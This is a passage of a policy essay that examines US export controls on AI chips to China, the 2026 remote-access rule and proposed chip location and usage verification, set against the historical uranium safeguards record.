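| Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | in force | licence for advanced chips sent to China and many other countries |
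| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | never enforced, rescinded November 2026 | worldwide licensing, with ceilings for most countries |
| Gulf approvals, 2025 | licences with binding terms | security and reporting requirements |
| H200 policy, January 2026 | in force | limits on quantity, buyer checks and testing for sales to China |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | in force | licence for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |
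| Chip Security Act | bill | location or inventory checks on exported chips |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | optional, soon compulsory for some customers | software that reports a chip's identity and location |

The October 2022 controls required licences that BIS would normally refuse, and Chinese buyers could not obtain the best chips by accepting inspection. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and a year later BIS tightened the limits to cover them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls assumed enforcement abilities they did not provide. Officials would have to check who was using a chip after its sale, notice when a middleman sent it on to China, and stop Chinese companies from renting the same computing power elsewhere.

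Renting was a large gap in the US export controls. The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it was unclear whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many of these countries' new data centres served Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China.

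The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer to trading supply for verification. It left the closest US allies largely free to buy chips, barred sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and capped sales to most of the rest. Companies could exceed the caps if they accepted security and reporting conditions. Chip companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took eighteen months to issue one.

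In the meantime, the United States negotiated deal by deal. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department published few details about them. These requirements are binding because they are attached to the companies' export licences, but they are not a general rule for the region.

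G42 had already made a more unusual concession, agreeing to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A buyer that gives up an alternative supplier has a worse fallback when it faces new conditions. Both Gulf companies wanted large numbers of the newest chips quickly, and China had nothing comparable to sell them.

### Selling the H200 to China

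The first conditional offer to China came after trade talks in late 2025. President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers or take manufacturing capacity away from them. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. A 25% tariff applied when the chips passed through the United States from Taiwan.

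Almost all of these checks happen before delivery. An American laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than its licence allows, but that test doesn't show where the chip is a year later or what its owner is training on it.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. China then limited what they could import. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, and that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters in a report published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies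 had received only about 10,000 each.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation there in the quarter to 25 October. Judging from the prices in the CNA report, a server with eight H200s had cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier, so $2.4 billion would buy about 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips. The real number may be higher, because the server price includes other parts, but it is still far below the 600,000 in Hong Kong. Nvidia must have sold most of those at another time or not yet counted them as Chinese sales.

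Nvidia gave no reason for stopping the shipments. Political pressure in Washington was growing, but Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that China had already largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese companies wanted the chips but their government stood in the way, so there was little chance to learn whether the companies would accept the American conditions on the H200.

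### Renting under the new rule

The replacement for the diffusion rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS measures this in total processing performance (TPP):

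TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The limit is a TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at 750. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might stay below it by renting from several unconnected operators. This would help more with running finished models than with training a large one, which needs thousands of chips working closely together.

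The rule also covers changes of use, so a data centre in Malaysia that buys chips for local customers needs permission if it later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership and treat a refusal to explain as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. It also adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company.

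The legal basis for the 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips is less secure than its wording suggests. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no chip, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it clearer authority. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies signs of a split inside the government, because BIS (2026) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS also argues that large rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, a claim that the law firm Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

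The rule threatens a much larger business than direct sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Direct sales to China, at the rate of the last quarter before the halt, would have been less than $10 billion a year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the forecast may include customers who have no Chinese clients but are subject to the new licence requirements. Even so, renting abroad seems to have become the main way for Chinese companies to use the best American chips. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

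Nvidia expected no loss of total revenue because other customers were already waiting for its newest chips. A seller with a long queue of customers can refuse buyers or impose conditions at little immediate cost. If the shortage ends, each refused order will cost chip companies more, and they will have stronger reasons to lobby against conditions.

### Finding the chips after sale

Smuggling has made it harder for politicians to avoid the question of checking chips after delivery. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore suspected of diverting chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he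 denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill became law to require a way of reliably detecting illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". The department could choose software, a feature of the chip, or regular audits at the buyer's site. The bill would not force the department to use a location check, which could work by having the chip answer a signal.

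Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, worries that an owner could move chips before a scheduled audit and return them afterwards. The concern is reasonable, although unannounced visits would be harder for a foreign government to accept. The law's wording gives the department enough discretion to require anything from a yearly inventory form to continuous monitoring.

Chip companies have questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, and Foster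 has nothing in writing.

Nvidia's own product supports Foster's basic point. In late 2025 the company confirmed that it had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, Wccftech reported. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, sends data to an online service where owners can also see each chip's temperature, power use and faults. Nvidia stressed that it could only read this data and could not alter the chips, which had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

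On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software lets them show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it did not say what would happen to a customer that refused.

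The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, a sixth of the number of H200s in Hong Kong. CSET puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not one data centre from another nearby. A larger weakness is that the customer installs the software. An honest operator can use it to prove that its chips are in place, but a smuggler will leave it out, and the authorities will learn only that some chips are not reporting. They would then need an accurate list of the chips that should be reporting, and someone to visit the site.

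Sturdier checks built into the chip would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop hardware that measures how much computing a chip has done, followed by another four years for enough of these chips to come into use. If work started in 2026, this would take until the early 2030s.

Nvidia announced its requirement while Congress was deciding whether to impose one. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three acts are likely to become law, but none had done so by early December. The White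 House had commented on the drafts without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### Beijing's objections

China reacted to location checks before the US required any. On 31 July 2025, less than three months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to monitor or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors and argued publicly that building them in would be dangerous.

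The regulator published no technical evidence, and China had other reasons to discourage purchases. Officials had been urging companies to use domestic chips, and that September they reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. The security complaint may have been partly a convenient argument for a policy already under way, but tracking proposals made the complaint more convincing. Even if Nvidia has no such plan, a Chinese company has to consider that software that reports a chip's location might later help someone disable it.

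By mid-2026 Beijing was allowing imports of American chips for uses where Chinese chips were weakest. The Information reported in July that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese processors for running the models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. After the November rule on remote access, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

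Chinese companies have been much keener on American chips than their government has. By the end of October an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with smuggled or otherwise diverted Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful card that complies with the export limits. These orders total over $35 billion at list price, though Nvidia may not deliver them all.

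For many Chinese companies, the best alternative to a licensed American chip has been another American chip, either one weak enough to need no licence or one obtained illegally. Researchers have reported numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never approved for sale to China. If large numbers of chips are being smuggled, new conditions on legal sales will achieve little until officials can reduce the smuggling.

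### How much China can make

Estimates of Chinese production differ so much that they support opposite policies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The highest recent figures come from Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes the new bills. The article gives no source for the figures.

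| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Number of Huawei AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | production capacity, all of 2025 | at most 200,000 |
| Townhall | shipments in China, first half of 2025 | more than 300,000 |
| Bloomberg | planned production of the 910C, 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Townhall | shipments in China, first half of 2026 | 572,000 |

Kessler was defending the controls and the former congressman was attacking them, so each had a reason to prefer his number. Some of the gap may come from what they counted. Huawei could ship chips from stock, including some with parts that TSMC made for an intermediary before that supply was cut off. The 910C also combines two processor dies in one package, which some analysts count as two chips. If the Townhall figures are roughly right, Huawei's shipments grew by up to 90% in a year.

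A count of chips overstates what China has gained, because each Chinese chip does less than one of Nvidia's. Huawei's 910C performs about 750 to 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 990 for Nvidia's H200 and at least 2,250 for a Blackwell chip. It also moves data to and from its memory at two-thirds of the H200's speed. Huawei's next chip, announced for early 2026, had about half the H200's speed on the 8-bit numbers that many AI models now use. In November 2026, Reuters still described the H200 as having capabilities that Chinese chips could not match, and the H200 is two generations behind Rubin, Nvidia's current family.

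Even if all 572,000 Huawei chips matched the 910C, they would have about as much raw computing power as 440,000 H200s, which is less than that of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Beijing was therefore holding back more computing power than Huawei had shipped in six months, while Chinese companies were paying triple the old price for it. Its willingness to give up that much for independence suggests that better terms from Washington would not have been enough to win over the Chinese government.

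Manufacturing is the main obstacle to China's AI chip output. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, has to use older ones, which need more steps to print the same circuit and produce more faulty chips. Memory is also in short supply. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies have been trying to make their own. Huawei said in September 2025 that its next chips would use memory it had developed itself. The Match Act would make both problems harder to overcome, if allied governments enforce it.

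Chinese suppliers have nevertheless taken much of their home market. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He was arguing for permission to sell there, and his figure excluded smuggled and rented chips. Nvidia briefly returned with H200 sales in 2026. In August 2026, James concluded that Chinese chips had already cornered the market.

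The former congressman blames American controls for Huawei's rise. He compares them with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and led foreign manufacturers to advertise satellites free of American parts. The chip controls surely gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. But in the first half of 2026, when his figures show shipments rising fastest, the US was loosening its rules on the H200 and China was keeping the chip out, so China's own policy must explain a good part of the growth.

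Huawei has barely begun to compete outside China. Kessler expected most or all of its 2025 output to stay in the country. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. If they were 910Cs, those chips would match the raw speed of about 1,000 Blackwell chips. The United States approved 35,000 Blackwell chips for each of the two Gulf companies. The Commerce Department had also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break American law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

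The threat of American penalties may have discouraged some foreign buyers, but Huawei also had few chips to export. Chinese companies were still short of computing power in late 2026, and Huawei could sell them almost everything it made.

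## How far the uranium record applies to chip verification

A government outside China that wanted to fill a large data centre in late 2026 therefore had little choice but American-designed chips. The case for chip verification, meaning checks on the location or use of exported chips, closely follows the uranium argument:

- US-controlled chips are much better than anything else a buyer can get.
- Buyers need them.
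- Verification costs buyers less than losing the chips would.
- The American advantage will last long enough to establish verification.

The first three resemble the monopoly explanation for the fuel agreements of the 1950s. For the fourth, Washington would have to predict whether the checks would be in place, and wanted for other reasons, before its leverage faded.

### How much better, and for whom

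The American lead in chips matters most to companies that train new models. Even the Chinese government allowed some H200 imports for training. A bank or hospital that only runs finished models can use a larger number of slower chips and pay for the extra electricity.

Better software also keeps reducing the computing power that developers need to reach a given level of ability, and Ansari counts this among the main threats to chip-based controls. But these improvements also help developers with better chips, so a company that wants to match the leaders still needs the best hardware.

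Buyers cannot easily avoid US controls by turning to new chip designers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November export rule, explains that factories anywhere now need a US licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the US government has approved or authorised the designer. Companies based in Israel, for example, cannot obtain the "authorized" status.

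G42 gave up its Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it, which is the best evidence that some buyers need American chips. But G42 was unusually ambitious, and a company that needs the newest chips for an ambitious project is less dependent on its supplier than a utility that needs fuel for a finished power station.

### Fuel runs out, chips fall behind

A reactor uses up its fuel, so its owner must keep buying more or eventually shut down. But if the United States stopped selling chips to a country, companies there could keep running the same models in their existing data centres for years.

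But they would soon fall behind if they were trying to train leading models. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power used in leading training runs has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a leading run would need 16 times as much computing power after two years, and a cluster that could once have finished one in three months would take four years. The threat of a cut-off is therefore much stronger against a company at the frontier than against one content with last year's models.

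Because chips age quickly, ambitious buyers also return for new orders, and the supplier can attach conditions each time. Those conditions don't cover chips already sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is over four times the number that Nvidia's location software covered in November 2026.

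Engineers could make a chip more like fuel by requiring regular renewal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a security processor that could stop the chip from working unless its owner installed updates regularly, for example every three months. Ansari describes a similar scheme from the research institute RAND, in which a chip's performance would fall to 1% of its normal level when its licence expired.

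Such a licence would give the supplier much more leverage than refuelling did. Neff and Jacoby estimated that most major nuclear countries could last for years without new uranium, whereas the owner of a chip with a three-month licence could use it for three months at most without a renewal. A careful buyer would value that chip less and have more reason to pay for an alternative, as European utilities did with enrichment.

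### Renting instead of importing

Uranium had no close counterpart to renting computing power from a cloud provider. The nearest would have been buying electricity from a reactor in another country.

Renting chips makes checks easier because the provider keeps the machines, records who uses them and for how long, and can end the service at once. Ansari rates both the records and the power to refuse service as usable today. The main weakness of both is that a provider sees only what customers use on its own machines, so it needs information from its competitors to judge a customer's total use.

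Buyers could also respond to conditions by renting chips instead of importing them, and many companies would do so if imported chips carried heavier checks than rented ones. The US government might welcome that, since the chips would stay with providers it can regulate. But renting from an American company is a poor substitute for owning chips if a government wants computing power on its own soil and under its own laws, so the option does little to reduce American leverage over that government.

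### Weighing uranium, counting computation

Nuclear bookkeeping works because the quantity of each uranium or plutonium isotope stays the same outside a reactor. Acton adds in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that inspectors measure imperfectly and check only samples, so they have statistical confidence rather than certainty. But the threat of early discovery can still deter a government from diverting material.

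Nuclear inspectors use environmental sampling to look for stray particles of uranium, which can reveal how far somebody enriched the material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sees no obvious AI counterpart to this method. A finished calculation leaves behind only heat, an electricity bill and whatever records the owner kept. Ansari compares sampling to monitoring a data centre's power use, but Baker's view is more accurate, because a power reading shows only that machines were running. Ansari notes that it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other evidence.

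Inspectors could instead keep accounts in chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how this would work. The owner declares what its chips did, a verifier confirms as much of the declared work as possible, and the owner then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run:

**unexplained computation = chips × hours × operations per chip-hour × unexplained share**

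If a site runs 100,000 H200s for a year and inspectors cannot explain 2% of the work, 17.5 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. Assuming for illustration that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they could have performed about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the unexplained time would be enough to train two models just over that threshold. Plutonium accounting had the same problem, since 2% of a large reactor's yearly plutonium output was enough for about one bomb.

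The amount of computation at which AI becomes dangerous also changes over time. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which somebody might make a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. AI has no comparable constant, because better methods let developers do more with the same computation. One group that Ansari cites has already recommended raising the European threshold tenfold, while others think that smaller models can be dangerous too. A trained model is also a file that people can copy, so a supplier that cuts off a customer's chips does not get back the models the customer trained on them.

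In one respect, chips are easier to track than uranium. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make even moderately advanced chips, while many countries have uranium ore. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres.

### Checks that exist and checks that need research

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms from published literature. The ratings are his own judgement, not the result of a survey of engineers. The table groups the mechanisms most relevant to exports.

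| Check | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | which chips are on site | usable now |
| Cloud providers' records | who rents computing power, and how much | usable now |
| Power monitoring | that a large cluster is running | usable now, but coarse |
| Chip registry | who should have each chip | needs engineering, no basic research |
| Location check by software | roughly where a chip is | needs engineering, no basic research |
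| Metering on the chip | how much computing it has done | needs research |
| Proof of training | that a model came from the declared training | needs research |

A location check can use the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Messages cross real networks more slowly than light travels, so the chip is usually much closer than that. Several servers in different places narrow the area further.

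Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. A demonstration with a willing owner is weaker evidence than a trial against a government that wants to hide its chips. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the secret key the main security problem. Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip was computing.

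Checking how AI chips are used requires more. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The second processor monitors the data and instructions that pass in and out. It could confirm a limited claim, such as that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model or the data. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules.

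Buyers and inspectors would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking apart and testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test a share *p* of them, the chance of catching at least one of *n* faulty devices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing one device in a thousand would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and a 95% chance of catching a batch of 3,000. The assurance is statistical, as it is with uranium. Ansari argues that chip security does not need to be perfect, as long as tampering costs ordinary companies more than compliance and leaves traces when a government attempts it.

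### What a buyer would give up

Chip verification would be fairly cheap. Aarne and Petrie use 5% and 10% of a chip's cost as examples of what the security hardware might add, which would be $50 million to $100 million on a $1 billion order. A software location check would cost far less. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres for large-scale AI work would cost at most slightly more than governments already accept for nuclear inspections.

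Secrecy is a bigger worry, because a data centre may hold valuable models and its customers' private data. Baker points out that governments similarly feared industrial espionage by nuclear inspectors, and that the IAEA reported in 1998 that nobody had substantiated a leak of safeguards information. That record is more reassuring about an international agency with strict rules than about American officials or Nvidia, which also sells to the buyer's competitors.

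The largest drawback is probably the fear of foreign control. Ansari considers remote shutdown technically possible after more research but politically speculative, because many governments would refuse to let another state shut down their chips. A location check doesn't require a shutdown mechanism, but a suspicious buyer may not believe that the chip lacks one.

The third premise is therefore plausible for location checks and site visits, but doubtful for chips that the United States could disable. The Gulf approvals of 2025 do not settle the question, because the Commerce Department published few details of the conditions the two companies accepted. Like the research-reactor agreements of the 1950s, the approvals may show only that buyers will accept light conditions.

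### Enough time?

Ansari estimates that the concentration of chipmaking on which American leverage depends could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. If work on metering computation on the chip began in January 2027 and followed the estimated timeline he cites, metering would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Even the fastest programme would be slightly too late for the pessimistic date, but the slowest would finish about a year before the optimistic one.

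The two dates are scenarios supported by little evidence. Ansari cites some assessments that put Chinese self-sufficiency years or decades away, and another that describes Chinese chips as approaching recent Western designs.

The uranium monopoly lasted longer than that, about 16 years from the first fuel agreements to the first Soviet contract with a Western customer. Common IAEA rules came six years after those agreements, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect after 15. If chip verification also took 15 years to become a treaty obligation, the American lead would be gone by then in both of Ansari's scenarios. In one of them, the lead would last long enough to establish common rules if that again took six years.

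Location checks and visits need much less time, so the fourth premise is stronger for them. Washington could establish both while it has the lead and add to them later if other governments agreed. It could not count on still having enough leverage in the 2030s to impose the stricter checks.

### What treaty research takes from nuclear history

Most research on AI verification draws on treaties between governments and says little about what a seller can demand. Baker examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Soviet arms limits and bans on nuclear tests, and found no known major failure of the strongest inspection system in each group. The IAEA's earlier, weaker safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, but no government is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under full-scope safeguards.

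He concludes from this that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than ones governments have already managed. This is good evidence that inspection can work once governments want it, but it does not show that a chip seller could get them to agree to it. A government that joins an arms treaty accepts inspectors because its rivals must accept them too. A government that buys American chips would get no promise about anyone else's behaviour, so it might reject inspections that it would accept under a treaty.

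Ansari recommends starting with domestic rules, then bilateral enforcement, then a treaty. He says that nuclear governance grew in the same way, from US–Soviet agreements to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the first US–Soviet limits on nuclear arms date from 1972, four years after the treaty opened for signature. The bilateral agreements that came before the treaty were between the United States and its fuel customers. His sequence may still be sensible, but the conditions the United States set for supplying fuel are a better precedent for bilateral enforcement.

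Two of Baker's findings also apply to chips. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one, which is a reason to start with light checks on chips. Nuclear-armed governments also offered to open their own commercial plants to IAEA inspection, which was reportedly critical in persuading other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The United States could likewise open some American data centres to the checks it asks of chip buyers, without waiting for a treaty.

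*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing the supplier's problem. It describes six largely independent ways to verify large-scale AI work: security features on the chip, two kinds of attached monitoring device, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Only the last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. The paper also suggests that verifying how exported chips are used could replace export bans on whole countries, which would give buyers something in return for accepting checks.

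### China as target and supplier

Acton calls American nuclear secrecy before 1954 "develop and deny", and the later sale of light-water reactors under inspection "develop and disseminate". The United States is doing both at once with AI chips, denying the best ones to China and selling them to other countries under conditions.

Early fuel customers were mostly allies or friendly neutral countries, and the United States wanted them to succeed with nuclear power. It was eager to help them and required inspection in return. It does not want China to succeed at the frontier of AI in the same way. Even if a Chinese company accepted every check, American officials might still refuse it the best chips because of what it could legally achieve with them. A buyer that expects to be refused anyway has no reason to accept inspection, so the bargaining formula is of little use in that case.

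China also determines how good an alternative other countries have to American chips. With uranium, France objected to being inspected, and the Soviet Union could compete with American fuel on a large scale. China could both refuse inspection and compete with American chips. The uranium record is therefore more useful for predicting what Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf states would accept than what China would.

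### One buyer, three markets

Suppose a country outside China wants chips for a national data centre. The numbers here are all illustrative and in arbitrary units. American chips are worth 100 to this buyer. If it refuses them, it can use a competitive Chinese chip worth 85 if one is available, or otherwise older or weaker chips worth 40. A software location check imposes a burden of 5, the same check with site visits imposes 12, and a chip that needs a regularly renewed American licence imposes 30.

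| Illustrative case | Best unchecked option | Tolerated cost of inspection | Checks the buyer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 40 | 60 | all three |
| Chinese rival without checks | 85 | 15 | location check, with or without visits |
| Chinese rival with matching checks | 40 | 60 | all three |

As with uranium, the United States regains its leverage when the rival supplier imposes matching terms. But if China's checks imposed a burden of only 10, the Chinese chip would be worth 75 after inspection. The buyer would then tolerate a burden of up to 25 from the United States and would refuse the licensed chip.

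The second case assumes that China can fill the whole order. Suppose it can supply only a share *q*, and the buyer fills the rest with the weaker chips:

**tolerated cost of inspection = 100 − [85q + 40(1 − q)] = 60 − 45q**

If China can supply a fifth of the order, the buyer still tolerates a burden of 51. The buyer refuses the licensed chip only when China can supply more than two-thirds of the order. A rival that makes a good chip but can supply few of them therefore reduces American leverage much less than you would expect from the chip's quality. The formula treats half a data centre as worth half as much as a whole one, which is reasonable for running finished models but not for training a very large model.

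The reliability of American supply also matters. If the buyer fears that Washington will cut it off no matter which checks it accepts, American chips may be worth only 85 to it. It would still accept all three checks if there were no rival supplier, but if a Chinese rival could fill the order without checks, it would tolerate no burden, not even the location check.

### Three ways to use the lead

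Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to use the US lead in AI chips now. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that without location checks the Commerce Department must either restrict exports broadly, which increases demand for Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept that some chips will be smuggled. The group says that with checks, the department could safely approve more sales.

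This argument is strong for countries that now need a licence, because the check would replace a likely refusal and leave the buyer better off. But it depends on Washington approving more exports in return. Similar promises that Congress made to fuel customers in 1978 achieved little, according to GAO.

Opponents fear that conditions will make buyers switch to other suppliers sooner. The former congressman writing for Townhall argues that a country's choice of chips also influences which software and services it adopts, so a lost customer is hard to win back. Huawei's programming tools could one day tie developers to its chips, as Nvidia's do now. Ansari cites a game-theory model that gives some support to this view. In the model, very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones let evasion continue.

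The uranium record supports part of this position. Customers turned to European enrichment mainly for security of supply, and the US did more harm by closing its order book in 1974 than by requiring inspections. This is a stronger argument against sudden changes, such as a worldwide chip rule that one administration issued and the next abandoned within four months, than against a light and stable check. Selling chips without conditions would not stop substitution in China, where the government held back H200s that companies wanted to buy.

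If the US and China agreed on common terms, there would no longer be an unchecked rival to account for. The five uranium suppliers hoped for the same result from a common front in 1959. Aarne and Petrie propose ways for two distrustful blocs to rely on the same hardware. For example, each could supply one of two guarantee processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. An international body would monitor production and keep a register of advanced chips, including older ones without the new hardware. Consumer graphics cards could probably stay exempt.

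China has good reasons to refuse. A newcomer can win customers by requiring fewer checks than the market leader, and by agreeing, Beijing would help protect the sales of a country that denies it the best chips. The two governments would also need to agree on what the checks were meant to prevent. Moscow seemed just as unlikely a partner until worry about West Germany helped change its mind about IAEA safeguards. Beijing would need a similar reason, such as fear of what other governments or terrorists might do with uninspected chips.
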